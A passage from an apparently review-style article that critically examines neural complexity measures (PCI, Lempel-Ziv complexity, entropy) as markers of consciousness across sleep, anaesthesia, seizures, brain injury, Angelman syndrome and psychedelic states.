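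Rosanova and colleagues suggest several ways in which an injury could make a waking cortex behave as if asleep. Damage to pathways from the brainstem could strengthen the potassium currents that silence neurons after they fire. Damage to the white matter could deprive surviving neurons of the excitation they normally get from other areas, or increase inhibition relative to excitation. Neurons in the thalamus might also switch to firing in bursts separated by long silences. If any of these is right, some patients may have lost the ability to produce complex responses without losing most of their cortex, and treatment might restore it.

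*Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* comes closer to testing the link with consciousness, because it keeps the sleep stage roughly constant. Researchers applied TMS to the parietal cortex of six healthy people over 29 nights of NREM sleep and then woke them. When people reported no experience, the response before waking had been larger and more like a slow wave, and phase-locking had been shorter, than when they reported one. This counts against the idea that OFF-periods only reflect being asleep. However, the result still depends on what people remember on waking, and six people is a small sample.

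### Changing the brake directly

The evidence so far is correlational. To show that bistability causes the loss of complexity, researchers need to manipulate it. Rosanova and colleagues cite an experiment that did this in isolated slices of cortex, using drugs that reduced bistability and made it easier for neurons to excite one another. The drugs restored both phase-locking and a version of PCI, but the increased excitability may account for some of this recovery. The slices were also presumably not conscious, so the experiment helps explain what raises PCI but provides little evidence about what makes a brain conscious.

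*Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity* simulates a network of spiking neurons with five levels of adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less responsive after firing, while keeping excitation the same. A 2-millisecond pulse never caused an OFF-period with the settings for waking and always caused one with the settings for deep sleep. The researchers chose the strength of the pulse to produce this contrast, so the contrast doesn't test the model. But the simulation does show that stronger adaptation can be enough to turn an ordinary response into an OFF-period. Because it models only a local circuit, it can't show how OFF-periods affect a response that spreads across the whole brain.

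### Rats under three anaesthetics

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) applied the perturbational method to living rats. They implanted a stimulating electrode in the motor cortex and recorded from the surface of the brain through 16 screws in the skull. They tested each rat awake and then anaesthetised deeply enough that it no longer reacted to a tail pinch.

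| Drug | Rats | PCIst awake | PCIst under the drug | Change in fast activity after the pulse | Phase-locking ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 9 | 42.4 | 6.6 | −0.8 dB | 0.13 s |
| Sevoflurane | 10 | 32.5 | 8.6 | −1.0 dB | 0.12 s |
| Ketamine | 8 | 41.8 | 21.1 | −1.5 dB | 0.23 s |

The change in fast activity is the difference between its level 80 to 180 milliseconds after the pulse and its level before the pulse. In awake rats, fast activity rose by about 4 dB and phase-locking lasted about 0.3 seconds. Under propofol and sevoflurane, the results matched the human pattern, with a putative OFF-period, an early end to phase-locking and a large drop in PCIst.

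A weak response to the pulse cannot explain this drop. When the researchers increased the current from 40 to 100 microamperes in five rats, the first part of the response grew by similar amounts during wakefulness and under propofol. Under propofol, stronger pulses caused deeper and longer silences, as the potassium account predicts, and PCIst stayed below its waking level in every rat.

Under ketamine, fast activity dropped at least as much as under the other two drugs, yet PCIst stayed much higher. Fast activity later rose again in about 90% of channels, compared with 33% under propofol, and some of this later activity was still phase-locked. The drop in phase-locking time from waking was not statistically significant. If the loss of fast activity marks a real OFF-period, then neurons can fall silent without ending the response to the pulse. PCIst seems to depend more on whether the response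 continues after the OFF-period than on whether an OFF-period occurs.

The ketamine result also differs from that of Sarasso and colleagues. PCIst fell by half in the rats, while PCI stayed close to the waking level in the dreaming volunteers. The rats might have had less conscious experience than the volunteers, but the difference could equally come from the dose, the species or the version of the index. Arena and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right because rats can't report dreams.

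### Silence in the waking mouse

Experiments in mice confirm that an OFF-period alone does not make a response simple. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* combined EEG with Neuropixels recordings of single neurons, so the researchers could observe silence directly instead of inferring it from a loss of fast activity. They sent electrical pulses into the motor or somatosensory cortex while the mice were free to rest or run on a wheel, and repeated the pulses under isoflurane.

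When a pulse reached the deep layers of the cortex in an awake mouse, nearby neurons fired within 25 milliseconds and then fell silent for about 125 milliseconds, a profound OFF-period. They then fired strongly again, and a second large wave appeared in the EEG about 180 milliseconds after the pulse. This rebound was missing under isoflurane. The waking cortex thus produced a complex response despite the OFF-period.

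The timing suggests that the thalamus restarts cortical firing. In the first burst, cortical neurons fired about 4 milliseconds after the pulse and thalamic neurons about 7 milliseconds later. In the rebound, thalamic neurons fired first, after about 148 milliseconds and often in rapid bursts, and cortical neurons followed 36 milliseconds later. The second EEG wave was also larger on trials in which more thalamic neurons fired in bursts, and this correlation was significant in all 13 mice analyzed.

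*Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* infers from this that a loop from cortex to thalamus and back produces the late part of the response. The inference is plausible, but the experimenters did not silence the thalamus to see whether the late response disappeared. Isoflurane removed the bursts, but it also acts on the cortex, so its effects can't isolate the role of the thalamus.

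The loop may also matter less in people. Human responses to TMS don't have the same two prominent peaks, and the deep neurons that send signals to the thalamus make up a smaller share of cortical neurons in primates than in mice. Magnetic pulses also excite the cortex differently than a current through an implanted electrode does.

Two further results make PCIst harder to interpret as a measure of consciousness. In awake mice, it averaged 52.7 when the pulse reached the deep layers and 35.6 when it reached the superficial ones. Arena and colleagues likewise found that scores rose with electrode depth in six awake rats. Because all the animals were awake, these differences reflect which neurons the pulse excites.

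Running also lowered the score. In eight mice, PCIst averaged 55.2 at rest, 39.9 during running and 14.0 under isoflurane. It seems unlikely that a mouse becomes less conscious when it starts to run. The researchers link the drop to fewer thalamic bursts during running. They could not completely rule out that some resting mice were asleep, but they tested the mice in the dark, when mice are normally most active. PCIst was still much higher during running than under isoflurane, so it may separate waking from anaesthesia even though differences within waking have other causes.

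### Recordings without a pulse

Researchers can also measure the complexity of ongoing activity inside the skull. Seizures help test whether consciousness depends on the amount of neural activity or on its differentiation, because neurons become extremely active but fire together, often over wide areas. If consciousness depended on the amount of activity, it should increase during a seizure, but people often lose awareness, as expected if consciousness fades when activity becomes more repetitive.

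*Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness* (Mateos, Guevara Erra and colleagues, 2017) studied seizures and sleep in nine people, using scalp EEG, intracranial EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. It used a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity that replaces the usual 0s and 1s with symbols for the order of neighbouring values. Three successive samples, for example, can be ranked in six ways, so each group of three gets one of six symbols.

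Complexity fell sharply during generalised seizures, which involve both sides of the brain, and recovered afterwards. One patient had seven seizures during the recording, and complexity fell in all of them. In sleep, complexity was lowest in the deepest stage. During REM sleep it was close to the waking level in most intracranial channels, which fits the fact that people often dream in that stage.

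The effect was more local in a patient with frontal lobe epilepsy. Complexity fell in the left frontal and temporal channels, where the seizure spread, but did not change in the two occipital channels examined. A low score in one part of the brain therefore can't show that a person is unconscious. This is a particular problem for implanted electrodes, which may cover only the affected region or miss it entirely.

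In a 2025 conference abstract from Stanford, *Intracranial EEG Complexity Decreases During Seizures and Sleep*, Chang, Machnik and colleagues made a similar comparison in eight patients with depth electrodes. They analysed random 20-second clips using multiscale entropy, which measures unpredictability over several timescales, and correlation dimension, which estimates how many variables are needed to describe a signal's behaviour. Complexity was highest in waking, lower in sleep and lowest in seizures, especially towards the end of the seizure. Both sleep (p = 0.008) and seizures (p = 0.016) differed significantly from waking, but the difference between seizures and sleep was not significant (p = 0.078).

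These results show that strong activity can go with low complexity, but they are weaker evidence about consciousness. A seizure often produces large, regular waves, which get a low score whatever the person is experiencing, and some people stay aware during seizures that affect only part of the brain. Chang and colleagues sorted their clips into waking, sleep and seizure, but did not separate seizures in which the patient stayed aware from those in which awareness was lost. Comparing those two kinds of seizure would be a much better test of whether complexity tracks consciousness or just the shape of the waves.

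The result can also depend on what the symbols describe. In *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*, Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017) applied Lempel-Ziv complexity to changing patterns of synchrony between channels. They marked each pair of channels as connected or unconnected at every moment and treated each overall pattern of connections as one symbol. This complexity was low in seizures and coma but stayed high in sleep, including stages they classed as unconscious. They interpret the high complexity in sleep as a sign that the sleeping brain is still processing information.

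A more technical reason may be that small, random changes in synchrony keep the score high. With 20 channels there are 190 pairs and about 10^57 possible patterns, and a change in a single pair counts as an entirely new symbol. In the same recordings, a simpler measure, based on how many ways the observed number of connections could be arranged, was highest in conscious states.

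## Does the diversity of ongoing EEG rise and fall with consciousness?

An ordinary EEG is cheap and widely available, whereas few patients have electrodes inside their skull and few hospitals can deliver magnetic pulses during an EEG. Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) suggest in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* that measures of ongoing activity may therefore be more practical than PCI for some clinical purposes. The diversity of this activity tends to fall when people lose consciousness, but it also falls for other reasons, so a low score from a single person is hard to interpret.

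### Propofol

Earlier studies had found that the Lempel-Ziv complexity of single EEG channels tends to fall under general anaesthesia. Schartner and colleagues tested whether the same holds for many channels together. They analysed EEG from their seven volunteers in four states: resting awake, mildly sedated with propofol, unresponsive, and awake again after recovery. The volunteers responded slowly to commands under mild sedation and stopped responding at about twice the propofol concentration. Each recording lasted 20 minutes, of which 9 to 14 remained after data cleaning.

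In every volunteer, average LZc and both coalition entropies, ACE and SCE, were lower in the unresponsive state than in waking. The researchers measured the size of each volunteer's difference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated a d above 0.8 as substantial. The table gives the number of volunteers, out of seven, whose scores were substantially higher in the first state than in the second.

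| Comparison | LZc | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake vs unresponsive | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Recovered vs unresponsive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Awake vs mildly sedated | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mildly sedated vs unresponsive | 3 | 5 | 5 |

No volunteer showed a substantial difference in the opposite direction in any of these comparisons. LZc and ACE were also lower in all seven unresponsive volunteers when the researchers used 25 electrodes over a single lobe, whichever lobe they chose.

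For each measure, one cut-off separated waking from unresponsiveness in all seven people. This does not establish a diagnostic test, because seven people are too few to show how often a cut-off would fail, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the scores. They also defined unconsciousness by behaviour, so a volunteer who was dreaming would have counted as unconscious. The propofol group in the 2015 PCI experiment reported no experiences afterwards, but those volunteers were more deeply anaesthetised.

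### Sleep

*EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience* applied the same three measures to scalp EEG during sleep. Average scores fell progressively from waking to N3, and the total drop was large compared with the differences between participants. The review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes low complexity as typical of sleep and anaesthesia.

But sleep also lowers arousal, and according to the study of sleep stages, the fall in diversity may mainly reflect this kind of physiological change. A follow-up supports this caution. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the effect of sleep stage but found little sign that complexity varies with dreaming.

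The direction of the effect also depends on which frequencies researchers analyse. *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* used only activity from 30 to 45 Hz, and in this band complexity was slightly higher in every sleep stage than in waking. Adjusting for muscle activity barely changed the result. The filter removes the slow waves that make the full signal repetitive during deep sleep, so it probably removes the main reason complexity normally falls.

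### Brain injury

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness*, recorded resting EEG from 14 minimally conscious and 11 vegetative patients, on average about four months after a stroke or head injury. They based each diagnosis on the best of five behavioural examinations within a week, which reduces the risk of missing occasional signs of awareness.

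They computed complexity in two ways. The ordinary version used each channel's median as the threshold between 0s and 1s. The permutation version, as in the seizure study, used symbols for the order of three neighbouring values. The table gives averages over all electrodes, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Group | Ordinary version | Permutation version |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.395 (0.037) | 0.913 (0.027) |
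| Minimally conscious | 0.269 (0.064) | 0.857 (0.036) |
| Vegetative | 0.212 (0.042) | 0.806 (0.039) |

According to the abstract, both versions distinguished all three groups, but in the detailed results only the permutation version significantly separated minimally conscious from vegetative patients (p = 0.001, against p = 0.355 for the ordinary version). The averages and standard deviations imply a Cohen's d of about 1.4 for the permutation version and 1.0 for the ordinary one. A d of 1.0 is still large, so the ordinary version might also separate the groups in a bigger sample.

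The permutation version also correlated more strongly with the patients' scores on a standard behavioural scale (r = 0.54, against a non-significant 0.24 for the ordinary version). Liu and colleagues think the ordinary version loses small, fast variations. During a large slow wave, the voltage can stay above the median for many samples, so a small ripple on the wave leaves the ordinary version's digits unchanged, but the permutation version registers it because it changes the order of neighbouring values.

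On average, ordinary complexity was 0.126 lower in minimally conscious patients than in healthy people, but only another 0.057 lower in vegetative patients. More than two thirds of the total drop therefore occurs between healthy people and patients who still show signs of awareness. These patients may be less conscious than healthy people, but they also have severe brain damage, and resting complexity can't distinguish the two explanations.

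### Resting EEG and PCI in the same patients

In *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues recorded resting EEG and responses to magnetic pulses in 39 minimally conscious patients and 39 healthy people. They graded the patients' resting EEGs by eye and found none that were normal. Ten were mildly abnormal, 22 moderately and seven severely. In the seven severe cases, slow delta waves dominated the whole scalp, much as in deep sleep.

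Even so, every patient's highest PCI was above the cut-off of 0.31. PCI did not differ significantly between the three grades (p = 0.81) or correlate with the amount of delta or alpha activity (alpha is the rhythm that dominates a healthy person's EEG at rest). A doctor relying on the resting EEG could easily have mistaken some of these patients for vegetative patients.

Casarotto and colleagues suggest that the slow waves come from limited areas of damaged cortex. Because the waves are large and the skull spreads them to distant electrodes, they can seem to involve the whole brain. But they aren't timed to the magnetic pulses, so averaging removes most of them and leaves the response of the healthier network. The researchers mention that the drug tiagabine similarly shifts the EEG strongly towards slow frequencies in people who remain conscious, and their PCI stays above the cut-off.

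The researchers described the resting EEG by its frequencies and did not compute its Lempel-Ziv complexity. Large slow waves would probably lower that too, especially in the ordinary version. The study can show that PCI detects conscious patients whom the resting EEG would miss. Because it included no vegetative patients, it can't show which method more often gives a high score to someone who is unconscious.

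The 39 high scores also do not independently confirm PCI's sensitivity. Of the 40 patients originally recruited, 28 came from the 2016 study that tested the cut-off, and that study's two minimally conscious patients who scored below the cut-off are apparently not among the 39.

### Looking for the pulse's answer in resting activity

If a complex response to a pulse depends on the brain's state at the time, some measure of resting activity might also reveal that state. To look for such a measure, Breyton and colleagues, in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, simulated 84 brain regions connected according to a scan of one healthy person's white matter. They varied the coupling, which is how strongly the regions influence one another.

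At intermediate coupling between the simulated regions, a simulated pulse could raise the complexity of the model's activity as much as fivefold. The pulse made little difference when coupling was weak and the regions behaved almost independently, or when coupling was strong and they settled into one stable pattern. Activity without a pulse was also most "fluid" around the same intermediate coupling, meaning that the regions kept switching between different patterns of connection.

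To measure fluidity in a real EEG, the researchers took short overlapping windows and calculated how closely the phases of every pair of electrodes were related in each one. Sixty electrodes form 1,770 pairs, so each window gives a pattern of 1,770 numbers. They then correlated each window's pattern with the patterns in the other windows. Fluidity is the variance of these correlations:

fluidity = Var[corr(FC(t1), FC(t2))]

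FC(t) is the pattern at time t, and the variance is over all pairs of windows that don't overlap. Fluidity is low if all pairs are equally similar, and high if some pairs are nearly identical and others are very different.

The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the model's ongoing activity rose sharply near the intermediate coupling but stayed high when coupling was stronger, even though a pulse then had little effect. At least in this model, diverse ongoing activity does not guarantee a complex response to a pulse.

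Breyton and colleagues then analysed recordings from 15 volunteers in the 2015 experiment with xenon, propofol and ketamine, five for each drug. Each volunteer had a resting EEG and a PCI score both awake and under anaesthesia. Of the 30 recordings, 20 came from people who were awake or who later reported dreaming under ketamine, and 10 came from people who reported no experience under xenon or propofol. A single fluidity cut-off separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, as did PCI.

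Lempel-Ziv complexity was less consistent. It was clearly lower than during waking in all five people under propofol and in three of the five under xenon. Under ketamine, it was lower in two people and higher in two, and in the fifth it overlapped with waking. The functional repertoire, which counts the different sets of electrodes that become active together in short bursts, was lower under anaesthesia in all 15 people, including those who were dreaming. It therefore seems to detect anaesthesia rather than the loss of experience.

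The result for fluidity is promising, but 100% is the accuracy of a cut-off on 30 recordings from 15 people, and accuracy in new people could be lower. Fluidity was also one of four resting measures that the researchers tried, which made a good match by chance more likely. The comparison also put Lempel-Ziv complexity at a disadvantage, because a channel received a 1 only when it was more than three standard deviations above its mean, so almost all the digits were 0s. LZc, with its threshold at the mean amplitude, might have done better.

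In the public reviews of *Spatiotemporal brain complexity*, the two reviewers were mainly concerned about the model. One objected that the researchers had identified bursts of shared activity by eye and that it was unclear which settings they considered optimal. The other asked for more detail about the model and doubted whether a measure based on stimulating single regions could capture relations between regions. The researchers replied that they measured the response of the whole network, and added a numerical measure of the bursts. Both reviewers were satisfied with the revision, although one still suggested publishing the code and data. Neither mentioned the small number of volunteers, which seems the more serious limitation for clinical use.

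### Children who are awake with the slow waves of sleep

Angelman syndrome is an unusually clear example of slow (delta) EEG waves occurring in conscious people. This rare genetic disorder causes severe developmental delay, and most people with it cannot speak. When awake, though, children with the syndrome act purposefully, and some communicate with gestures or devices. Their waking EEG contains huge delta waves, with over ten times the usual power at the peak frequency of about 2.8 Hz.

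In *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020) compared waking and sleep within the same recording session in 35 of these children, aged one to ten, who have large slow waves in both states. They used a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity that covers 20 timescales, and a form of entropy that, unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, does not give high scores to white noise. Both were higher in waking, with typical effect sizes of 0.63 and 0.69, which suggests that complexity does not simply indicate whether an EEG contains large slow waves.

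To make the comparison harder, the researchers then chose the waking segments with the most abnormal slow waves and the sleep segments least likely to contain dreams, judging by the EEG over the parietal cortex. The effects were almost unchanged, at 0.64 and 0.67. Adjusting for delta power increased them to 2.42 and 1.92. The adjustment probably also removed much of the ordinary variation between recordings, so the adjusted figures may exaggerate the contrast, but slow waves alone don't explain it.

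Muscle activity is a possible alternative explanation. Fast activity more than doubled in the waking segments, in a pattern that suggested tense neck muscles, and this could have raised complexity at fast timescales. But Lempel-Ziv complexity also differed at delta frequencies, where muscles contribute little, and the effects there were larger than average.

Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*, also studied Dup15q syndrome, in which the EEG is nearly the opposite of that in Angelman syndrome. Children with Dup15q syndrome have extra copies of the stretch of chromosome that is often missing in Angelman syndrome. Their EEG contains unusually strong fast activity, which can persist in sleep. The researchers trained computer classifiers to distinguish waking from NREM sleep in 34 children with Angelman syndrome, then tested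 the classifiers on 11 children with Dup15q syndrome and 37 children with neither disorder.

Entropy-based features performed significantly better than frequency-based ones in 12 of 18 comparisons and never performed worse. Only six features scored at least 0.9 on their own in all three groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four were versions of permutation entropy, which measures how unpredictable the order of neighbouring values is. The other two measured how much the order at one electrode reveals about the order at a distant one.

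Ordinary Lempel-Ziv complexity was not among the six. Like the results of Liu and colleagues, this suggests that measures based on the order of neighbouring values work better on abnormal EEGs. The broad idea that activity is more varied in waking than in sleep therefore has better support here than Lempel-Ziv complexity, the index most studies use.

Both studies show that complexity can distinguish waking from sleep despite very unusual brain rhythms. They can't separate consciousness from arousal, because the two change together when a child falls asleep. The 2020 study compared each child only with themselves, so it doesn't show that a waking child with Angelman syndrome would score above a cut-off based on other children.

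### Drowsiness, concentration and age

Scores also change in people who remain conscious. In the propofol experiment, LZc fell substantially in four of the seven volunteers under mild sedation, while they could still respond to commands. A drowsy patient might show a similar fall. Liu and colleagues therefore paused recordings to rouse patients who seemed sleepy, and Frohlich and colleagues excluded drowsy periods altogether. These precautions make comparisons cleaner, but they also mean the published averages come from unusually alert patients. In routine practice, where nobody may be watching for drowsiness, a sleepy patient could score lower than they would in a study.

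A mildly sedated person is arguably a little less conscious, but this is harder to argue of someone who is concentrating. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* reports that EEG complexity is usually lower during focused attention than during rest or mind-wandering. Someone concentrating on a sound may have a narrower range of thoughts than someone daydreaming, but is no closer to being unconscious. If the lower score reflects experience at all, it reflects what the person is experiencing rather than how conscious they are.

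Both complexity measures also correlated with age at some timescales in the 35 children with Angelman syndrome. This would affect comparisons between children of different ages, but not between waking and sleep in the same child. Brains keep changing throughout adulthood, so a cut-off based on healthy young volunteers may not suit an elderly patient.

### From group averages to a single patient

The results of Liu and colleagues show that a measure can separate groups well and still misclassify many individuals. If the permutation scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a d of 1.4 puts the best cut-off halfway between the two averages, 0.7 standard deviations from each. About 24% of minimally conscious patients would then score below the cut-off, and about 24% of vegetative patients above it. With the ordinary version's d of 1.0, both figures would be about 31%. These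 estimates depend on the behavioural diagnoses being correct, but some patients diagnosed as vegetative may be conscious.

Recording more patients would make the group averages more precise but would not move the two bell curves further apart. Combining many features of the resting EEG might help, but Casarotto and colleagues mention classifiers of this kind with a sensitivity below 70%. PCI detected over 90% of minimally conscious patients in each of the two studies that tested its cut-off, but the classifiers were tested on different patients, so the comparison is rough.

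The clearest results for resting EEG come from comparing the same people before and after propofol, or awake and asleep. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people in age, skull thickness and brain damage. Doctors usually have no recording of an unresponsive patient from a time when they knew the patient was conscious, so they have to compare the patient with other people, and these differences can affect the result.

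*A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* notes that there is still no established way to measure a person's state of consciousness objectively. Until there is, resting diversity is probably most useful for following the same patient over days or weeks, with the same electrodes and settings. A clear rise would be a reason to repeat the behavioural examination or measure PCI, once doctors had checked for muscle activity and any change in sedatives. A single low score should not count as evidence that the patient is unconscious.

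## Do psychedelics and dreams show that more diversity means richer experience?

Drowsiness and concentration can lower the diversity of brain activity in people who remain conscious, while psychedelic drugs raise it above its ordinary waking level. Some researchers infer that even above this level, more signal diversity means a richer or more varied experience. But a rich experience need not be varied, as when someone spends an hour absorbed in one overwhelming vision. The counting argument for neural differentiation concerns variety, whereas questionnaires about psychedelics mostly measure how strong or strange the experience was.

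### LSD, ketamine and psilocybin

The first evidence came from *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine, LSD* (Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2017), which reanalysed MEG recordings from three experiments. Volunteers rested with their eyes open after receiving a placebo or a drug. The drugs were LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and ketamine at a dose too low for anaesthesia. The clearest change was in LZs, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of single channels. The table shows how many people had higher LZs on the drug than on placebo, and how many had a large rise (a Cohen's d above 0.7 across their two-second segments).

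| Drug | People | Higher LZs | Group p-value | Large rise | Large rise after correction for the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 14 | 86% | 0.13 | 57% | 0% |
| Ketamine | 19 | 89% | 0.002 | 74% | 0% |
| LSD | 15 | 100% | < 0.001 | 93% | 0% |

According to the abstract, diversity was reliably higher for all three drugs, but under psilocybin no diversity measure changed significantly. The correction in the last column uses phase-randomised surrogates. After this correction, LZs was still higher in most people, and the increase was significant for ketamine and LSD, but it was no longer large in anyone. Changes in the spectrum, mainly a loss of alpha activity, therefore account for much of the effect, though apparently not all of it.

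Schartner and colleagues also compared the rise in diversity with 14 questionnaire items, their average, and a rating participants gave in the scanner. Under psilocybin and ketamine, people with a larger rise in spectrum-corrected LZs tended to report a more intense experience overall (r above 0.5). The two people whose LZs did not rise under psilocybin also had the weakest experiences. Under LSD, only the scanner rating correlated strongly with the rise in diversity. The LSD questionnaire asked about the peak of the experience, which came about two hours before the scan, and this may explain why its answers did not correlate strongly.

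These correlations are exploratory. With 16 ratings, three diversity measures and three drugs, there were 144 correlations, and about seven would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 by chance alone. No item correlated strongly with diversity under all three drugs. The average is also a doubtful measure of richness, because one of its 14 items asks whether the person's thinking was muddled.

Schartner and colleagues place the psychedelic state above normal waking on a scale of signal diversity, but they advise caution about calling it a "higher" level of consciousness. That caution is justified, because the data don't show that someone on LSD is more conscious than they were before taking it, though their experience may be very unusual.

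### DMT, minute by minute

Ratings are hard to compare between people because one person's "intense" may be another's "mild". Following the same person over time reduces this problem, and DMT suits this because an injection takes effect within seconds and largely wears off within 20 minutes. Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, gave DMT to 13 people, who lay with their eyes closed and rated the intensity of the experience every minute.

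In the 12 people with usable EEG, LZs rose sharply and followed the intensity ratings, which peaked after two to three minutes. At the back of the head, this relationship remained after correction for the spectrum. An interviewer questioned the volunteers the next day and scored the visual, bodily and emotional aspects of their experience for each minute. LZs followed the visual and emotional scores but was not significantly related to the bodily ones. This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because it links diversity to particular kinds of experience in the same people.

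However, when a drug quickly enters and then leaves the brain, everything it affects rises and falls together. LZs also followed the concentration of DMT in the blood, and heart rate might well have done the same. The loss of alpha correlated with the ratings about as often as LZs did. At the peak of the experience, a slower rhythm of about 7 Hz emerged, so the most intense minutes brought a new kind of regularity as well as more diversity.

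A later experiment, *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI*, again found a widespread rise in Lempel-Ziv complexity, which was larger when people rated the experience as more intense. *Network control energy reductions under DMT relate to serotonin receptors, signal diversity* found that EEG diversity rose as control energy fell (r = −0.35). Control energy is an fMRI-based estimate of how much input the brain needs to move from one state to another. When the researchers used only the 20 minutes after the injection, the correlation shrank to −0.11, so most of it apparently came from the difference between before and after the drug. Other correlations over time could have the same problem.

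The rise in Lempel-Ziv complexity after psychedelics is well established. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* cites one MEG study and four EEG studies that found it. Results from fMRI are less consistent. One earlier fMRI study found a rise in one form of Lempel-Ziv complexity after LSD but not after psilocybin.

### The entropic brain hypothesis

The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris, who co-wrote the MEG study and the first DMT study, proposed with colleagues in 2014 that psychedelics enrich experience by making spontaneous brain activity more varied. According to their entropic brain hypothesis, the entropy (unpredictability) of this activity indicates how rich a conscious state is. The hypothesis therefore predicts low entropy in deep sleep and anaesthesia, and higher entropy under psychedelics than in normal waking.

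Timmermann and colleagues explain that the hypothesis applies only within a "critical zone", a limited range of states between rigid order and disorder. It therefore does not imply that a brain full of random noise would have the richest experience. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If entropy rose and experience became poorer, a defender could say that the brain had left the zone. To rule out that reply, researchers would have to locate the zone's upper edge independently of what people report.

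### Measuring PCI under psychedelics

PCI can help distinguish a more complex brain from a noisier one, because it largely excludes activity unrelated to the pulse. If psychedelics made the interactions between brain areas more complex, PCI should rise along with the diversity of ongoing activity.

Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, tested this in ten people before and during a low-dose infusion of ketamine. LZc and both coalition entropies rose significantly, but PCI averaged 0.53 before the drug and 0.55 during it (p = 0.41). With only ten people, the data are compatible with a change in PCI anywhere from a slight fall to a rise of roughly 0.07. Even that rise would be small next to the drop of about 0.3 in deep sleep.

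The rise in LZc was also small, about 0.01. Opening the eyes raised it by about 0.02, with or without the drug. If LZc measured richness directly, looking around a dimly lit operating theatre would have enriched these people's experience more than ketamine did, even though on ketamine they reported vivid imagery and a feeling of separation from their bodies.

The psilocybin experiment in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* was larger and better controlled. Its 22 participants received psilocybin on one day and a placebo on another, and neither they nor the researchers were told which was which, although the effects of psilocybin are easy to notice. Neither PCI nor PCIst changed significantly at any of the three stimulation sites, but LZc rose under psilocybin when participants had their eyes closed (p < 0.001).

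With the eyes open, however, LZc did not rise significantly, and the researchers delivered the magnetic pulses only in that condition. Neither measure changed significantly in the one condition where the two can be compared directly, so the psilocybin results are weaker evidence that the measures diverge than they first appear. The ketamine study is stronger evidence, because LZc also rose with the eyes open.

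### Why might diversity rise without PCI?

PCI could have a ceiling. Farnes and colleagues note that nobody had measured a value above the normal waking range, which extends to about 0.7. The formula allows higher scores, but a real brain may be unable to produce a response that is more complex and still the same after every pulse. But a ceiling alone is not a full explanation, because the average during ketamine was 0.55, which left most people room for a higher score.

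Farnes and colleagues prefer to distinguish the capacity for consciousness, which PCI would measure, from its current content, which LZc would reflect. This fits the finding that closing the eyes, which removes most visual content, lowers LZc but leaves PCI about the same. If LZc follows content, it should also follow what people report, but the evidence for this is poor. In the ketamine study, only anxiety correlated significantly with LZc (r = 0.72). Reports of complex imagery tended to go with a smaller rise in LZc with the eyes closed (r = −0.59, p = 0.07), the reverse of what the claim predicts. In the psilocybin study, no correlation between either complexity measure and the ratings reached 0.5. Studies with samples of 10 and 22 could easily miss a moderate relationship, but these results provide no positive evidence of one.

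A simpler explanation is the loss of alpha. A strong alpha rhythm repeats about ten times a second, which makes the signal more predictable, so weakening it should raise Lempel-Ziv complexity. In the psilocybin study, LZc was higher when alpha was weaker, both on the drug and on placebo. After correction for the spectrum, single-channel complexity remained significantly higher under psilocybin at only a few electrodes. Opening the eyes also suppresses alpha, which can explain why it raises complexity too. But the loss of alpha may accompany richer visual experience, so this explanation does not rule out a link between complexity and the content of experience.

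Muscle activity could produce the same pattern of results, because it affects ongoing recordings more than PCI. Schartner and colleagues found traces of it in the LSD recordings, so they removed frequencies above 30 Hz from all three datasets before computing diversity. Diversity still rose, and the rise was largest over the occipital and parietal cortex, where the loss of alpha was also greatest. Muscle activity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, although some muscle activity lies below 30 Hz.

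The brain itself may also become noisier. Farnes and colleagues suggest that higher diversity with an unchanged PCI could mean that activity is more chaotic but not more complex. They also suggest that differentiation might increase while integration decreases, so that the two changes cancel out in PCI. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and several could be partly right.

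### Eyes open, music and film

Changing what people see and hear while they are on the drug provides a more direct test. *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) analysed MEG recordings from 17 people who received LSD on one day and a placebo on another. They rested with their eyes closed, listened to ambient music with their eyes closed, looked at a dot, and watched a silent nature documentary. The recordings came from the same LSD experiment that Schartner and colleagues used, so they do not independently confirm the original rise.

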